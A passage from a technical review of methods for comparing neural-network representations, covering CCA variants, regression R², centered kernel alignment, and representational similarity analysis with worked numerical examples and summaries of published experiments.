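A canonical variable thus gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original activations. Network A's canonical variables are u₁ and u₂, and its neurons are 3u₁ and u₂, so the weights are 3 and 1. The score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.75.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the directions carried a signal common to both layers, up to a rotation, and the rest were independent noise. As the share of signal directions fell, the unweighted mean increasingly underestimated the common structure. PWCCA remained largely stable, and SVCCA performed between the two. They gave the noise a smaller magnitude than the signal, which favours any method that weights directions by size. They defend this choice by pointing to network compression, where removing small weights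 does little harm.

PWCCA takes its weights from X alone, so exchanging the networks can change the score. The weights also depend on the neuron axes, because the formula sums absolute values over neurons. For example, a network with columns u₁ + u₂ and u₃ shares only the mixture u₁ + u₂ with A. Its PWCCA score with A is 0.5 when the weights come from A. Rotating A's activations by 18.4 degrees changes the score to 0.42 or 0.58, depending on the direction.

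### The link to linear regression

Linear regression predicts each neuron of X from a weighted sum of the neurons of Y. The usual summary is R², the share of X's total variance that the best prediction explains:

R² = 1 − min_W ‖X − YW‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F = ‖Q_YᵀX‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F

Predicting A from B recovers neuron 1 perfectly and neuron 2 not at all, so R² = 9/10 = 0.9. The score is invariant to invertible linear transformations of Y but not of X, because the formula replaces only Y with an orthonormal basis.

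Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations in PWCCA turns it into regression R²:

R² = Σᵢ α′ᵢρᵢ² / Σᵢ α′ᵢ, where α′ᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩²

This follows from the singular value decomposition Q_YᵀQ_X = LΣRᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ contains the canonical correlations. The canonical variables of X are the columns of H = Q_X R, and HᵀX contains all the inner products ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩. Their squares sum to ‖X‖²_F because H spans the same space as X. Multiplying each row of HᵀX by its correlation gives ΣHᵀX = LᵀQ_YᵀX. The squared entries of this matrix sum to ‖Q_YᵀX‖²_F because L preserves the lengths involved. Dividing this sum by ‖X‖²_F gives the formula for R².

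For A and B, CCA weights the shared and unshared directions equally, PWCCA weights them 3 to 1, and regression weights them 9 to 1. The squares also make regression insensitive to rotations of X. In the example with u₁ + u₂ and u₃, regression gives 0.5 before and after the rotation.

Canonical ridge, a method from 1976, penalizes large weights in the search for correlated sums, so a direction with squared singular value λ counts in proportion to λ/(λ + κ), where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalization, different penalties give R²_CCA, regression R² and linear CKA as special cases. With κ = 1 for both networks and the normalization that leads to CKA, A and B score 0.76. They do not recommend the method for exploratory comparisons, because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and the result would depend on the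 number of inputs.

### Layers that settle from the bottom up

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to study how the layers of a convolutional network and a residual network (whose blocks add their output to their input) changed during training on CIFAR-10. They compared every layer at several points in training with every layer at the end. Layers near the input reached their final representations first, followed by higher layers, except at the very top. They found the same order in a recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time.

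This suggested a way to save computation, called Freeze Training, which stops updating each layer of the convolutional network at a fixed point in the schedule. The third layer of ten, for example, would stop after 30% of training. In the residual network, whole blocks were frozen in the same way. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, freezing reduced the computation needed for training and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. This is better evidence than the similarity scores that lower layers finish learning first, because freezing layers that still needed to change should have lowered accuracy.

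Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions that SVCCA finds matter to the network. They compared the same layer in two training runs, then restricted a layer of 512 neurons to its top 25 directions. The network stayed nearly as accurate without retraining. Reaching the same accuracy took far more than 25 neurons when they were chosen at random or for having the largest activations. The directions were also spread over many neurons. Keeping 100 neurons chosen for their importance to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those 20 directions. In another test, they reduced each of the last five layers to 35% of its size with hardly any loss of performance.

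When Raghu and colleagues compared networks from different training runs, they found the first and last layers similar but the middle ones different. Kornblith and colleagues later questioned whether the difference came from the networks or from the measure, since SVCCA usually failed to match corresponding layers of separately trained convolutional networks at any threshold they tried.

### Memorizing networks, wide networks and learning rates

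A network can fit randomly shuffled image labels only by memorizing them. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on one fixed set of shuffled labels, all to near-zero training loss. As measured by PWCCA, early layers were equally similar within both groups. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. The memorizing networks resembled each other no more than they resembled the networks trained on true labels, even though they had all learned the same shuffled labels.

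At the output layer, networks within each group agreed closely on the training images, as the low loss required. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels agreed closely. Unweighted CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern, but the unweighted mean did not show the increase in similarity over the last two layers. Euclidean and cosine distances between the raw activations did not separate the groups.

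Morcos and colleagues then varied layer width from a quarter to seven times the standard size, with five networks at each width. They compared random subsets of 128 filters to keep the sizes equal. Wider networks had more similar representations. As width grew, the PWCCA distance (one minus the score) fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 in trained networks but only from about 0.67 to 0.63 in untrained ones, so width alone explains little of the effect.

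The distance between networks correlated at −0.96 with their test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that distance might therefore predict accuracy without a validation set. However, the networks differed in width, which could affect both distance and accuracy. Evidence from networks of a single width would be more convincing.

They also compared 200 networks with the same architecture but different initializations and learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates. An earlier study had grouped the same networks by how robust they were to the removal of filters, and its clusters matched these almost perfectly. In this case, differences in CCA distance did correspond to a difference in behaviour.

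Clusters can also reflect the architecture more than the task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks for each of three tasks, including one that required storing three bits. When compared using SVCCA with about 95% of the variance kept, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. Some trained networks were more similar to untrained networks of the same type than to trained networks of another type.

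### Convolutional layers and the number of inputs

For convolutional layers, grid positions can be treated as rows of the activation matrix or as extra columns, depending on which layers are being compared. Raghu and colleagues treat them as rows when comparing the same layer across training runs or time steps, because each position then covers the same patch of the image in both versions. For 10,000 images, a 32-by-32 grid and 64 filters, this gives 10,240,000 rows and 64 columns. Neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches, so the rows are far from independent.

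Positions in different layers may have no natural correspondence. Raghu and colleagues therefore treat every combination of position and filter as a separate column, which gives 10,000 rows and 65,536 columns in the same example. CCA gives any two matrices of this size a score of 1 if both have full rank, by the theorem in the previous section. In the memorization experiment, Morcos and colleagues instead average each filter's activations over all positions. This leaves 10,000 rows and 64 columns but discards information about where in the image each filter responded.

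The wide matrices also require a lot of computation. Raghu and colleagues reduce it with a Fourier transform, which rewrites each filter's grid of activations as a sum of waves. If the probe set includes every shifted copy of each image, and the layers treat the image edges as joined, different waves are uncorrelated. CCA can then process one wave at a time, using matrices of only 64 by 64. By their rough formula, the example then takes about 3 × 10⁷ operations instead of about 10¹². In an ImageNet network, different waves were nearly uncorrelated even without the shifted copies.

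CCA needs many more inputs than neurons, even when the matrices are not too wide for the theorem. If X and Y are unrelated random layers, the expected value of R²_CCA is p₂/(n − 1), because a random space of p₂ dimensions captures, on average, that share of any pattern over n centred inputs. Two such layers of 512 neurons would score about 0.51 with 1,000 inputs and 0.05 with 10,000. The mean canonical correlation would be higher still, since each correlation is at least as large as its square. SVCCA lessens the problem by reducing the number of columns. Kornblith and colleagues used the larger CIFAR-10 training set when comparing architectures to give the CCA-based methods a better chance.

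### Where CCA is still useful

Low CCA scores can be informative because so many linear transformations leave the score unchanged. Morcos and colleagues built a recurrent network whose state rotates at each step. CCA scored the states at different steps as the same, an equivalence that Euclidean and cosine distances did not reveal. In trained recurrent language models, CCA found little similarity between the state at an early step and the state at the last of 20. A linear remixing could not explain the difference, so the states must have changed nonlinearly.

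CCA also suits comparisons in which small components matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the distance between the original and altered layers exceeded the distance between models with different random seeds. PWCCA reached this point when about 55% of the components had been deleted, earlier than CKA or Procrustes distance. By then, a linear classifier trained on the layer to judge the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80% to 75% accuracy.

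The same sensitivity makes PWCCA unreliable for identifying which layers correspond. On average across five pairs of BERT models, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues still found that PWCCA performed far better than the unweighted CCA scores.

The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) recommends CCA for comparisons between networks, including biological ones. In these comparisons, the canonical variables can be more useful than the average correlation because they show which patterns over the inputs the two systems share. A regression score suits directional questions better, such as how much of a brain recording a model can predict.

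## Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks in 2019. Unlike canonical correlation analysis, CKA takes into account how much variance lies along each direction. For each network, it builds an n-by-n table of similarities between the n inputs, and its score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables.

### From a kernel to a cosine

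A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes the activations for two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The simplest is the linear kernel, which is the inner product of the two rows. Other kernels are equivalent to first mapping the activations into another space, often a much larger one, and taking the inner product there. The calculation has four steps:

1. Apply the kernel to every pair of inputs in each network. This gives two Gram matrices, K for the first network and L for the second.
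2. Centre both matrices by computing CKC and CLC, where C is the centring matrix. This moves the average input to the origin of the kernel's space.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the centred matrices, sum the products and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC(K, L) = tr(KCLC)/(n − 1)².
4. Divide by the size of the two matrices: CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

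The score cannot exceed 1 because it is a cosine, and it cannot be negative because the inner product of two Gram matrices is a sum of squares. A score of 1 means that the centred Gram matrices are the same up to a scaling factor.

With the linear kernel, the identity ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖YᵀX‖²_F turns the formula into

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

In the two-network example, the numerator is 81. AᵀA and BᵀB both have 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a Frobenius norm of √82. Linear CKA is therefore 81/82, or about 0.99, even though a linear readout can recover the label from A but not from B.

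Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With the linear kernel, it is the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of neurons, one from each network, so it can miss nonlinear dependence. For example, if one network has the single column u₂ and another has columns u₁ and u₃, their linear CKA is 0, even though the product of the second network's two neurons equals the first network's activations up to a factor of two.

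### Why the matrices need centring

Kornblith and colleagues identify linear CKA with two earlier statistical coefficients, Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951) and Robert and Escoufier's RV coefficient (1976). The kernel version comes from research on choosing a kernel for a learning task. In 2001, Nello Cristianini and colleagues proposed comparing a kernel's Gram matrix with an ideal matrix built from the labels, but did not centre the matrices. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added the centring and argued that the measure does not work well without it.

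Cortes and colleagues give an example with only two distinct points. A fraction α of the data lies at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest lies at (1, 0) with the label +1. The kernel is the inner product plus one. It separates the classes perfectly, so its alignment with the labels should be 1. Centred alignment is 1 for every mix of the two classes, but uncentred alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which falls to 0.71 when the classes are equally common. They also correlated the alignment of various kernels with their accuracy on five datasets. With centring, the correlation was at least 0.94 on every dataset. Without centring, it was at least 0.86 on four datasets but −0.45 on the fifth.

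The same problem can occur in neural networks because many neurons have an average activation well above zero. For example, two neurons with activations u₂ + 5 and u₃ + 5 have uncorrelated responses to the four inputs, so their CKA is 0, but their uncentred alignment is 0.98.

### CKA as a weighted form of CCA

The singular value decomposition shows how linear CKA differs from canonical correlation. Substituting X = U_X S_X V_Xᵀ and Y = U_Y S_Y V_Yᵀ gives

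YᵀX = V_Y S_Y U_YᵀU_X S_X V_Xᵀ

V_Y and V_X have orthonormal columns, so removing them leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged. Each entry of the remaining matrix is the inner product of a column uᵢ of U_X and a column u′ⱼ of U_Y, multiplied by the two matching singular values. Let λᵢ and λ′ⱼ be the squared singular values, which are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrices. Squaring and summing the entries then gives

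CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²))

The mean squared canonical correlation, R²_CCA, uses the same inner products but weights them all equally. CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their eigenvalues, so pairs with more variance along both directions count more. If all the eigenvalues are 1 and the layers are equally wide, the two scores are the same. Unlike PWCCA, CKA weights the two networks symmetrically and can be computed without a matrix decomposition.

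In the two-network example, the shared direction u₁ has an eigenvalue of 9 in each network and adds 9 × 9 = 81 to the numerator. The remaining directions, u₂ in A and u₃ in B, each have an eigenvalue of 1. A perfect match between them would add only 1, so their complete mismatch lowers the score by 1/82. The same pair scores 0.5 with CCA, 0.75 with PWCCA and 0.9 with regression.

The network with columns 3u₃ and u₂, from the discussion of linear invariance, shares only the weak direction u₂ with A, so their CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. Yet a linear readout can recover the label from both networks. CKA rates B as more similar to A than this network is, which is the wrong order for this label. That order would make sense for a question that depended mostly on the large component.

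Kornblith and colleagues examined which directions trained networks share by applying one network's Gram matrix to the eigenvectors of another's. An eigenvector is shared if both matrices scale it by a similar amount and barely turn it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initializations, the shared eigenvectors were mainly those with the largest eigenvalues. The shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the layer before the output, it had about ten, the same as the number of classes.

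### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

The most common nonlinear choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²))

The RBF kernel k(x, x′) equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* (Williams, 2025) shows that the squared distance in this kernel's space is 2 − 2k(x, x′), which levels off as the original distance increases. With a small bandwidth, the kernel's values differ between near and far pairs but are almost the same for all far pairs. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so the score stays the same when all activations are scaled by the same factor.

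The RBF kernel can detect some of the dependence that the linear kernel misses. The network with column u₂ and the network with columns u₁ and u₃ have a linear CKA of 0. Their RBF CKA is 0.17 when σ equals the median distance and 0.58 when σ is a fifth of that distance.

But it doesn't help distinguish A from B. Their score is 0.993 when σ is the median distance and rounds to 1.000 when σ is a fifth of that. At the smaller bandwidth, only the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) are close enough to count as similar, and these pairs are the same in both networks.

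As the bandwidth grows, RBF CKA converges to linear CKA, as proved by Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. The main steps are short:

1. When σ is large, the exponent is close to zero, so the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²).
2. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves the squared distances, multiplied by −1/(2σ²).
3. Centring a table of squared distances multiplied by −1/2 gives exactly the centred linear Gram matrix.
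4. The remaining factor of 1/σ² cancels when CKA divides by the size of the matrices.

The gap between Gaussian RBF CKA and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ² as the bandwidth σ grows. How large σ must be for the two scores to nearly agree depends on what Alvarez calls eccentricity, the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance. To make the kernel respond to nonlinear structure, he recommends a bandwidth that, measured in median distances, is below the eccentricity. In high-dimensional layers, most distances tend to be similar and the eccentricity is close to 1, so even a bandwidth of a few median distances gives nearly linear behaviour. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) explains the convergence geometrically. As σ grows, the arrangement of the inputs in the kernel's space approaches a shrunken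 copy of their original arrangement.

Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear kernel by default. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, warn that an RBF kernel with an untuned bandwidth may have the same limitations as a linear one. They compared 1,000 points on a Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) with matching points on an S-shaped curve, which differs from the roll only in how it bends. RBF CKA gave the two shapes a low similarity score when the bandwidth σ was set to the median distance, but detected the match with a smaller bandwidth. Because the shapes are artificial, the result does not show how often the bandwidth matters in trained networks.

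### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a "sanity check" for comparing measures on real networks. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random initialization, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10. For every layer of every network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was at the same position. They excluded the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

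They repeated the test on their ten English-to-German Transformer encoders, with 12 sublayers each, and recorded activations at four locations within each sublayer. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. For Transformers, it gives the lowest and highest percentages across the four locations.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
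| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | Not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
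| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always identified the corresponding layer, while most of the CCA-based measures did no better than chance. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the final division, identified it only 22.2% of the time. Without that division, a layer with large activations can be the highest-scoring match for almost any other layer.

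On Transformers, every measure did much better than the 8% expected from guessing, but linear CKA had no clear advantage. Mean squared canonical correlation beat it at three of the four locations. One likely reason is that the Transformer sublayers all have the same width, unlike the convolutional layers, so a bias towards wide layers can't cause errors.

The test therefore gives good evidence that CKA can identify a layer's position in a small convolutional network despite a change of random seed. However, the test uses only the ranking of the scores, so passing it does not show that a score of 0.9 means strong similarity. A measure could pass with scores of 0.3 for corresponding layers and 0.2 for all others. The test also assumes that corresponding layers are the most similar, which is plausible but not independently confirmed here. In principle, a measure could pass by comparing only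 one property of the representations, if that property changes with depth and stays stable across seeds. The test does not cover deliberate changes to a representation. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity* (2022) finds that CKA is sensitive to a large class of simple transformations.

### Early conclusions about depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to study what happens when a network has too many layers. They repeated the layers of a ten-layer convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 94.8%, but the deepest version, with 66 layers, reached only 91.3%. More than half of that network's layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that those layers added little.

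They checked this by training a linear classifier on the activations of each layer. In the shallower networks, accuracy kept improving with depth, but in the 66-layer network it stopped improving less than halfway through. This supports the claim of redundancy much more strongly than the CKA scores alone, because the classifiers measure what the layers contribute to the task. Residual networks did not show the same pattern.

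Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to compare networks of different depths. Early layers of one network resembled early layers of the other, and later layers resembled later layers, which suggested that the extra layers in a deeper network fit between the existing ones. In another experiment, wider networks trained from different initializations had more similar representations, as Morcos and colleagues had found using PWCCA. The CKA scores approached 1 as width increased, and did so at smaller widths for early layers than for later ones.

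A further experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Their early layers were similar on images from either dataset, but their later layers were not. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so architecture alone does not explain why the early layers were similar. This fits the common view that early layers learn general features and later layers specialize.

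Two image classifiers might have a high CKA score only because both group images by class. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each CIFAR-10 class and averaged the results. The pattern was similar to that for all images together, so the networks also represent the relationships among images within a class similarly.

### Computing CKA in small batches

Large networks make the calculation difficult because the standard method needs the activations for the whole probe set at once. For 10,000 images and a layer with 65,536 values per image, that is about 655 million numbers, or 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, reduce the memory required by splitting the inputs into batches. They average the three HSIC values in the CKA formula over all batches and only then divide:

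CKA = mean HSIC₁(K, L) / √(mean HSIC₁(K, K) · mean HSIC₁(L, L))

K and L are now the Gram matrices of a single batch. The usual HSIC estimate is biased by an amount that depends on the number of inputs, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* warns that this can give even random matrices high scores. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use an unbiased estimate:

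HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Here n is the batch size, and K̃ and L̃ are the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The formula requires at least four inputs. For the two-network example, with all four inputs in one batch, it gives a CKA between A and B of 143/146, or about 0.98.

Averaging over batches works because HSIC₁ for the full probe set is an average over all ordered sets of four different inputs, and a random split is equally likely to place any such set within one batch. The expected value of the batch average therefore equals the full value, and the average approaches it as the number of random splits grows. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times.

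Nguyen and colleagues used centered kernel alignment to compare residual networks of many widths and depths. In networks without an unusually long run of similar layers, layers at the same relative depth resembled each other, so a layer halfway through a wide network was similar to one halfway through a deep network. The largest networks did contain such runs, which Nguyen and colleagues traced to a single dominant principal component. Removing some of the blocks in these runs hardly affected accuracy.

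### Comparing language models

Researchers now also use CKA to compare language models. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Layers at similar depths had the highest scores, in a nearly one-to-one correspondence. The paper cites this as support for transferring knowledge between models through their layer outputs instead of their weights.

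In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) asked whether CKA predicts how well two models work together. They paired 23 models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in all 276 possible combinations, including each model with itself. The main probe set was 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of every passage. For each pair, they then computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results.

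This average compares early layers with late ones, as well as corresponding layers with each other. Early and late layers usually differ, so even a model paired with itself scores below 1. The highest score was 0.92, for Phi-4 with itself. The lowest was 0.106, for two Gemma 3 models of different sizes, even though models from the same family generally had higher scores. When Potter and colleagues instead matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, identical models scored 1 and the two Gemma models scored 0.288.

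The pairs then played four cooperative games and did four creative tasks. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs in a regression that controlled for differences between individual models. More similar pairs also produced fewer distinct responses in the creative tasks. The results held for probe sets of mathematical problems and factual questions, and similarity remained a significant predictor after the researchers controlled for model family, size and a shared tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).

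These results show that CKA can provide information about behaviour that simple facts about the models do not, but they do not show that similar representations cause cooperation. For example, Potter and colleagues could not measure how much training data the models shared, and shared data could make models both more similar and better at guessing each other's words. They also note that CKA cannot identify which features of the representations are responsible. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives the same caution about its use of linear CKA to compare language models trained from different seeds.

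## Comparing tables of distances: representational similarity analysis

CKA compares tables of inner products between inputs. Neuroscientists usually compare tables of distances instead, which is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* to compare models with brain recordings, whose channels do not match a model's neurons. Channels also do not match across people, species or recording methods. For example, an electrode may record a single cell, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) add in *Representational geometry* that fitting a map between such channels generally takes a separate set of experimental data.

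RSA avoids the map by comparing distances within each system:

1. Record each system's activations for the same n inputs.
2. Choose a measure of distance and apply it to every pair of inputs. The results fill an n-by-n representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal.
3. List the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each RDM.
4. Correlate the two lists.

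For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compares responses to 24 objects in fMRI, in electrical recordings from the scalp and in the layers of a convolutional network. Each source gives a table of 276 distances, however many channels it has.

The procedure leaves two choices open, which *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, calls the inner and outer functions. The inner function compares two inputs within a system, and the outer function compares the two resulting tables.

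### Choosing a distance between inputs

Euclidean distance, squared or not, depends on both the pattern of activity and its strength.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of the activation matrix. Like Euclidean distance, it doesn't change when the rows are rotated together, but it is also unaffected by their lengths. Two inputs that barely activate a layer can therefore have a large cosine distance. For example, the rows (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) have a cosine distance of 1 but a Euclidean distance of only 0.014. Centring the columns can change cosine distances because angles depend on the origin.

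Correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between two rows, taken across neurons. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each row's mean. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call it a popular choice and note that it ignores the overall level of activation, so it complements analyses of that level.

However, a row's mean depends on the neuron axes, so correlation distance is not invariant to rotation. In the two-network example, networks A and B have identical correlation distances, (0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0) for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4). Rotating A by 45 degrees, so that its neurons become (3u₁ − u₂)/√2 and (3u₁ + u₂)/√2, changes its list to (2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2), and the Pearson correlation with B's list falls from 1 to −0.5. Two neurons are an extreme case, because the correlation between two rows depends only on whether the same neuron is more active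 in both. In a layer of thousands of neurons, subtracting the mean removes one direction among many.

Measurement noise in brain recordings inflates the distances, because it makes even identical patterns look different. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, recommend cross-validated distances, which multiply the difference between two patterns in one part of the data by the difference between the same two patterns in an independent part. The noise then averages out, but the estimates become somewhat more variable.

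In a simulation where the data contained only noise, slightly correlated (0.15) between neighbouring conditions, each of two models should have won half of the time. With ordinary distances and Pearson correlation, one of them won 76.8% of the time. Cross-validated distances and cosine similarity removed this bias. A trained network without random components gives the same activations every time it runs on the same input, so the correction matters mainly for comparisons that involve a brain.

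### Choosing how to compare the tables

With squared Euclidean distances, the lists for A and B are:

- A: (1, 9, 10, 10, 9, 1)
- B: (1, 10, 9, 9, 10, 1)

The score depends heavily on the outer function:

| Comparison | Changes to the distances that it ignores | A with B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Multiplying all of them by a positive number | 0.99 |
| Pearson correlation | The same, and adding a constant to all of them | 0.98 |
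| Spearman correlation | Any change that preserves their order | 0.50 |

Pearson correlation uses the size of each distance. The two short distances lie far below the mean of 6.67 in both networks and account for about two thirds of the variation in each list, so exchanging the 9s and 10s hardly affects the result. Spearman correlation first replaces the distances with ranks, here 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 after averaging ties. The step from 9 to 10 then counts as much as the step from 1 to 9. If the second neuron's activations were 100 times smaller in both networks, the Pearson correlation would be almost exactly 1, but the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5.

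Ranks do not detect the difference in linear readout between A and B, despite the lower Spearman score. The network with columns 3u₃ and u₂ has a Spearman correlation of −1 with A, even though a linear readout can recover the same label from both. Ranks still depend on the large component, because it determines which distances are short.

The procedure skips the diagonal because it is zero in every RDM, so including it can inflate the correlation. In the example, it would raise the Spearman correlation between A and B from 0.5 to 0.8. In brain data, according to *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017), the diagonal should reflect how reliably a condition evokes the same pattern, but researchers typically do not estimate this.

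Diedrichsen and colleagues base the choice of measure on what a model predicts. If it predicts only which distances are larger, they recommend a rank correlation. If it predicts relative sizes, they use Pearson correlation with ordinary distances or cosine with cross-validated ones. Unlike Pearson correlation, cosine keeps the zero point, which can help distinguish models. In one of their simulations, two models grouped the conditions in the same way and differed only in the ratio of within-group to between-group distances, and accuracy in selecting between them with Pearson correlation was at chance.

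In practice, the choice can matter much less than it does for A and B. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* measured how closely different people's brain responses to scenes matched in each region of the cortex. Across regions, the scores from Pearson and Spearman correlation correlated at 0.99. CKA scores correlated with the Pearson scores at 0.91, but were relatively higher in a region of the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower in early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. These figures concern the ranking of regions, so the measures could still give different absolute values for the similarity of the same two responses.

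### When RSA and CKA are the same

Squared Euclidean distances contain the same information as centred inner products. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, building on his 2024 paper, uses this to show that one change to RSA makes it identical to CKA. The algebra is short:

1. Let K be a network's Gram matrix and D its table of squared distances, so that Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.
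2. If k is the column of diagonal entries of K, then D = k1ᵀ + 1kᵀ − 2K.
3. Multiply by the centring matrix C on both sides. Since C1 = 0, the first two terms vanish and CDC = −2CKC.
4. The cosine between two such tables is unaffected by the factor of −2. It therefore equals the cosine between the centred Gram matrices, which is CKA.

In network A, every row of the full RDM has a mean of 5, so centring subtracts 5 from all 16 entries. The result is −2 times the Gram matrix, and its cosine with B's table is 81/82, the same as linear CKA. After centring, the diagonal is no longer zero, because it measures how far each input lies from the average input.

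The equivalence requires all of these steps. Pearson correlation on the upper triangle subtracts only one mean from the whole list and omits the diagonal. For A and B the difference is slight (0.98 against 0.99), but it can be large. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to three inputs with 1, −1 and 0, and a neuron in another network responds with 1, 1 and −2. The neurons are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), which have a cosine of 1/3 and a Pearson correlation of −1.

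Williams notes that the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 1/3 for any arrangement of three points in a plane. Centring removes this lower bound, so the score ranges from 0 to 1. He considers the bound arguably undesirable but leaves open whether researchers should always centre their RDMs.

The result also covers nonlinear kernels. CKA with an RBF kernel corresponds to a centred form of topological RSA, a variant that flattens large distances to emphasize which inputs are neighbours. The result also applies to correlation distance, with the correlation between two rows as the kernel. It does not extend to Spearman correlation between RDMs, because the derivation no longer holds when distances are replaced by their ranks.

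When a CKA study and an RSA study disagree, the cause must therefore be the centring, the choice of distance or kernel, the outer function, or the data, not the use of inner products in one and distances in the other. The bounds that Cortes and colleagues derived for estimating CKA from a limited number of inputs also apply to centred RSA, as do the results of *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. Machine learning researchers can likewise use the statistical methods that neuroscientists developed for RSA.

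### Distance correlation

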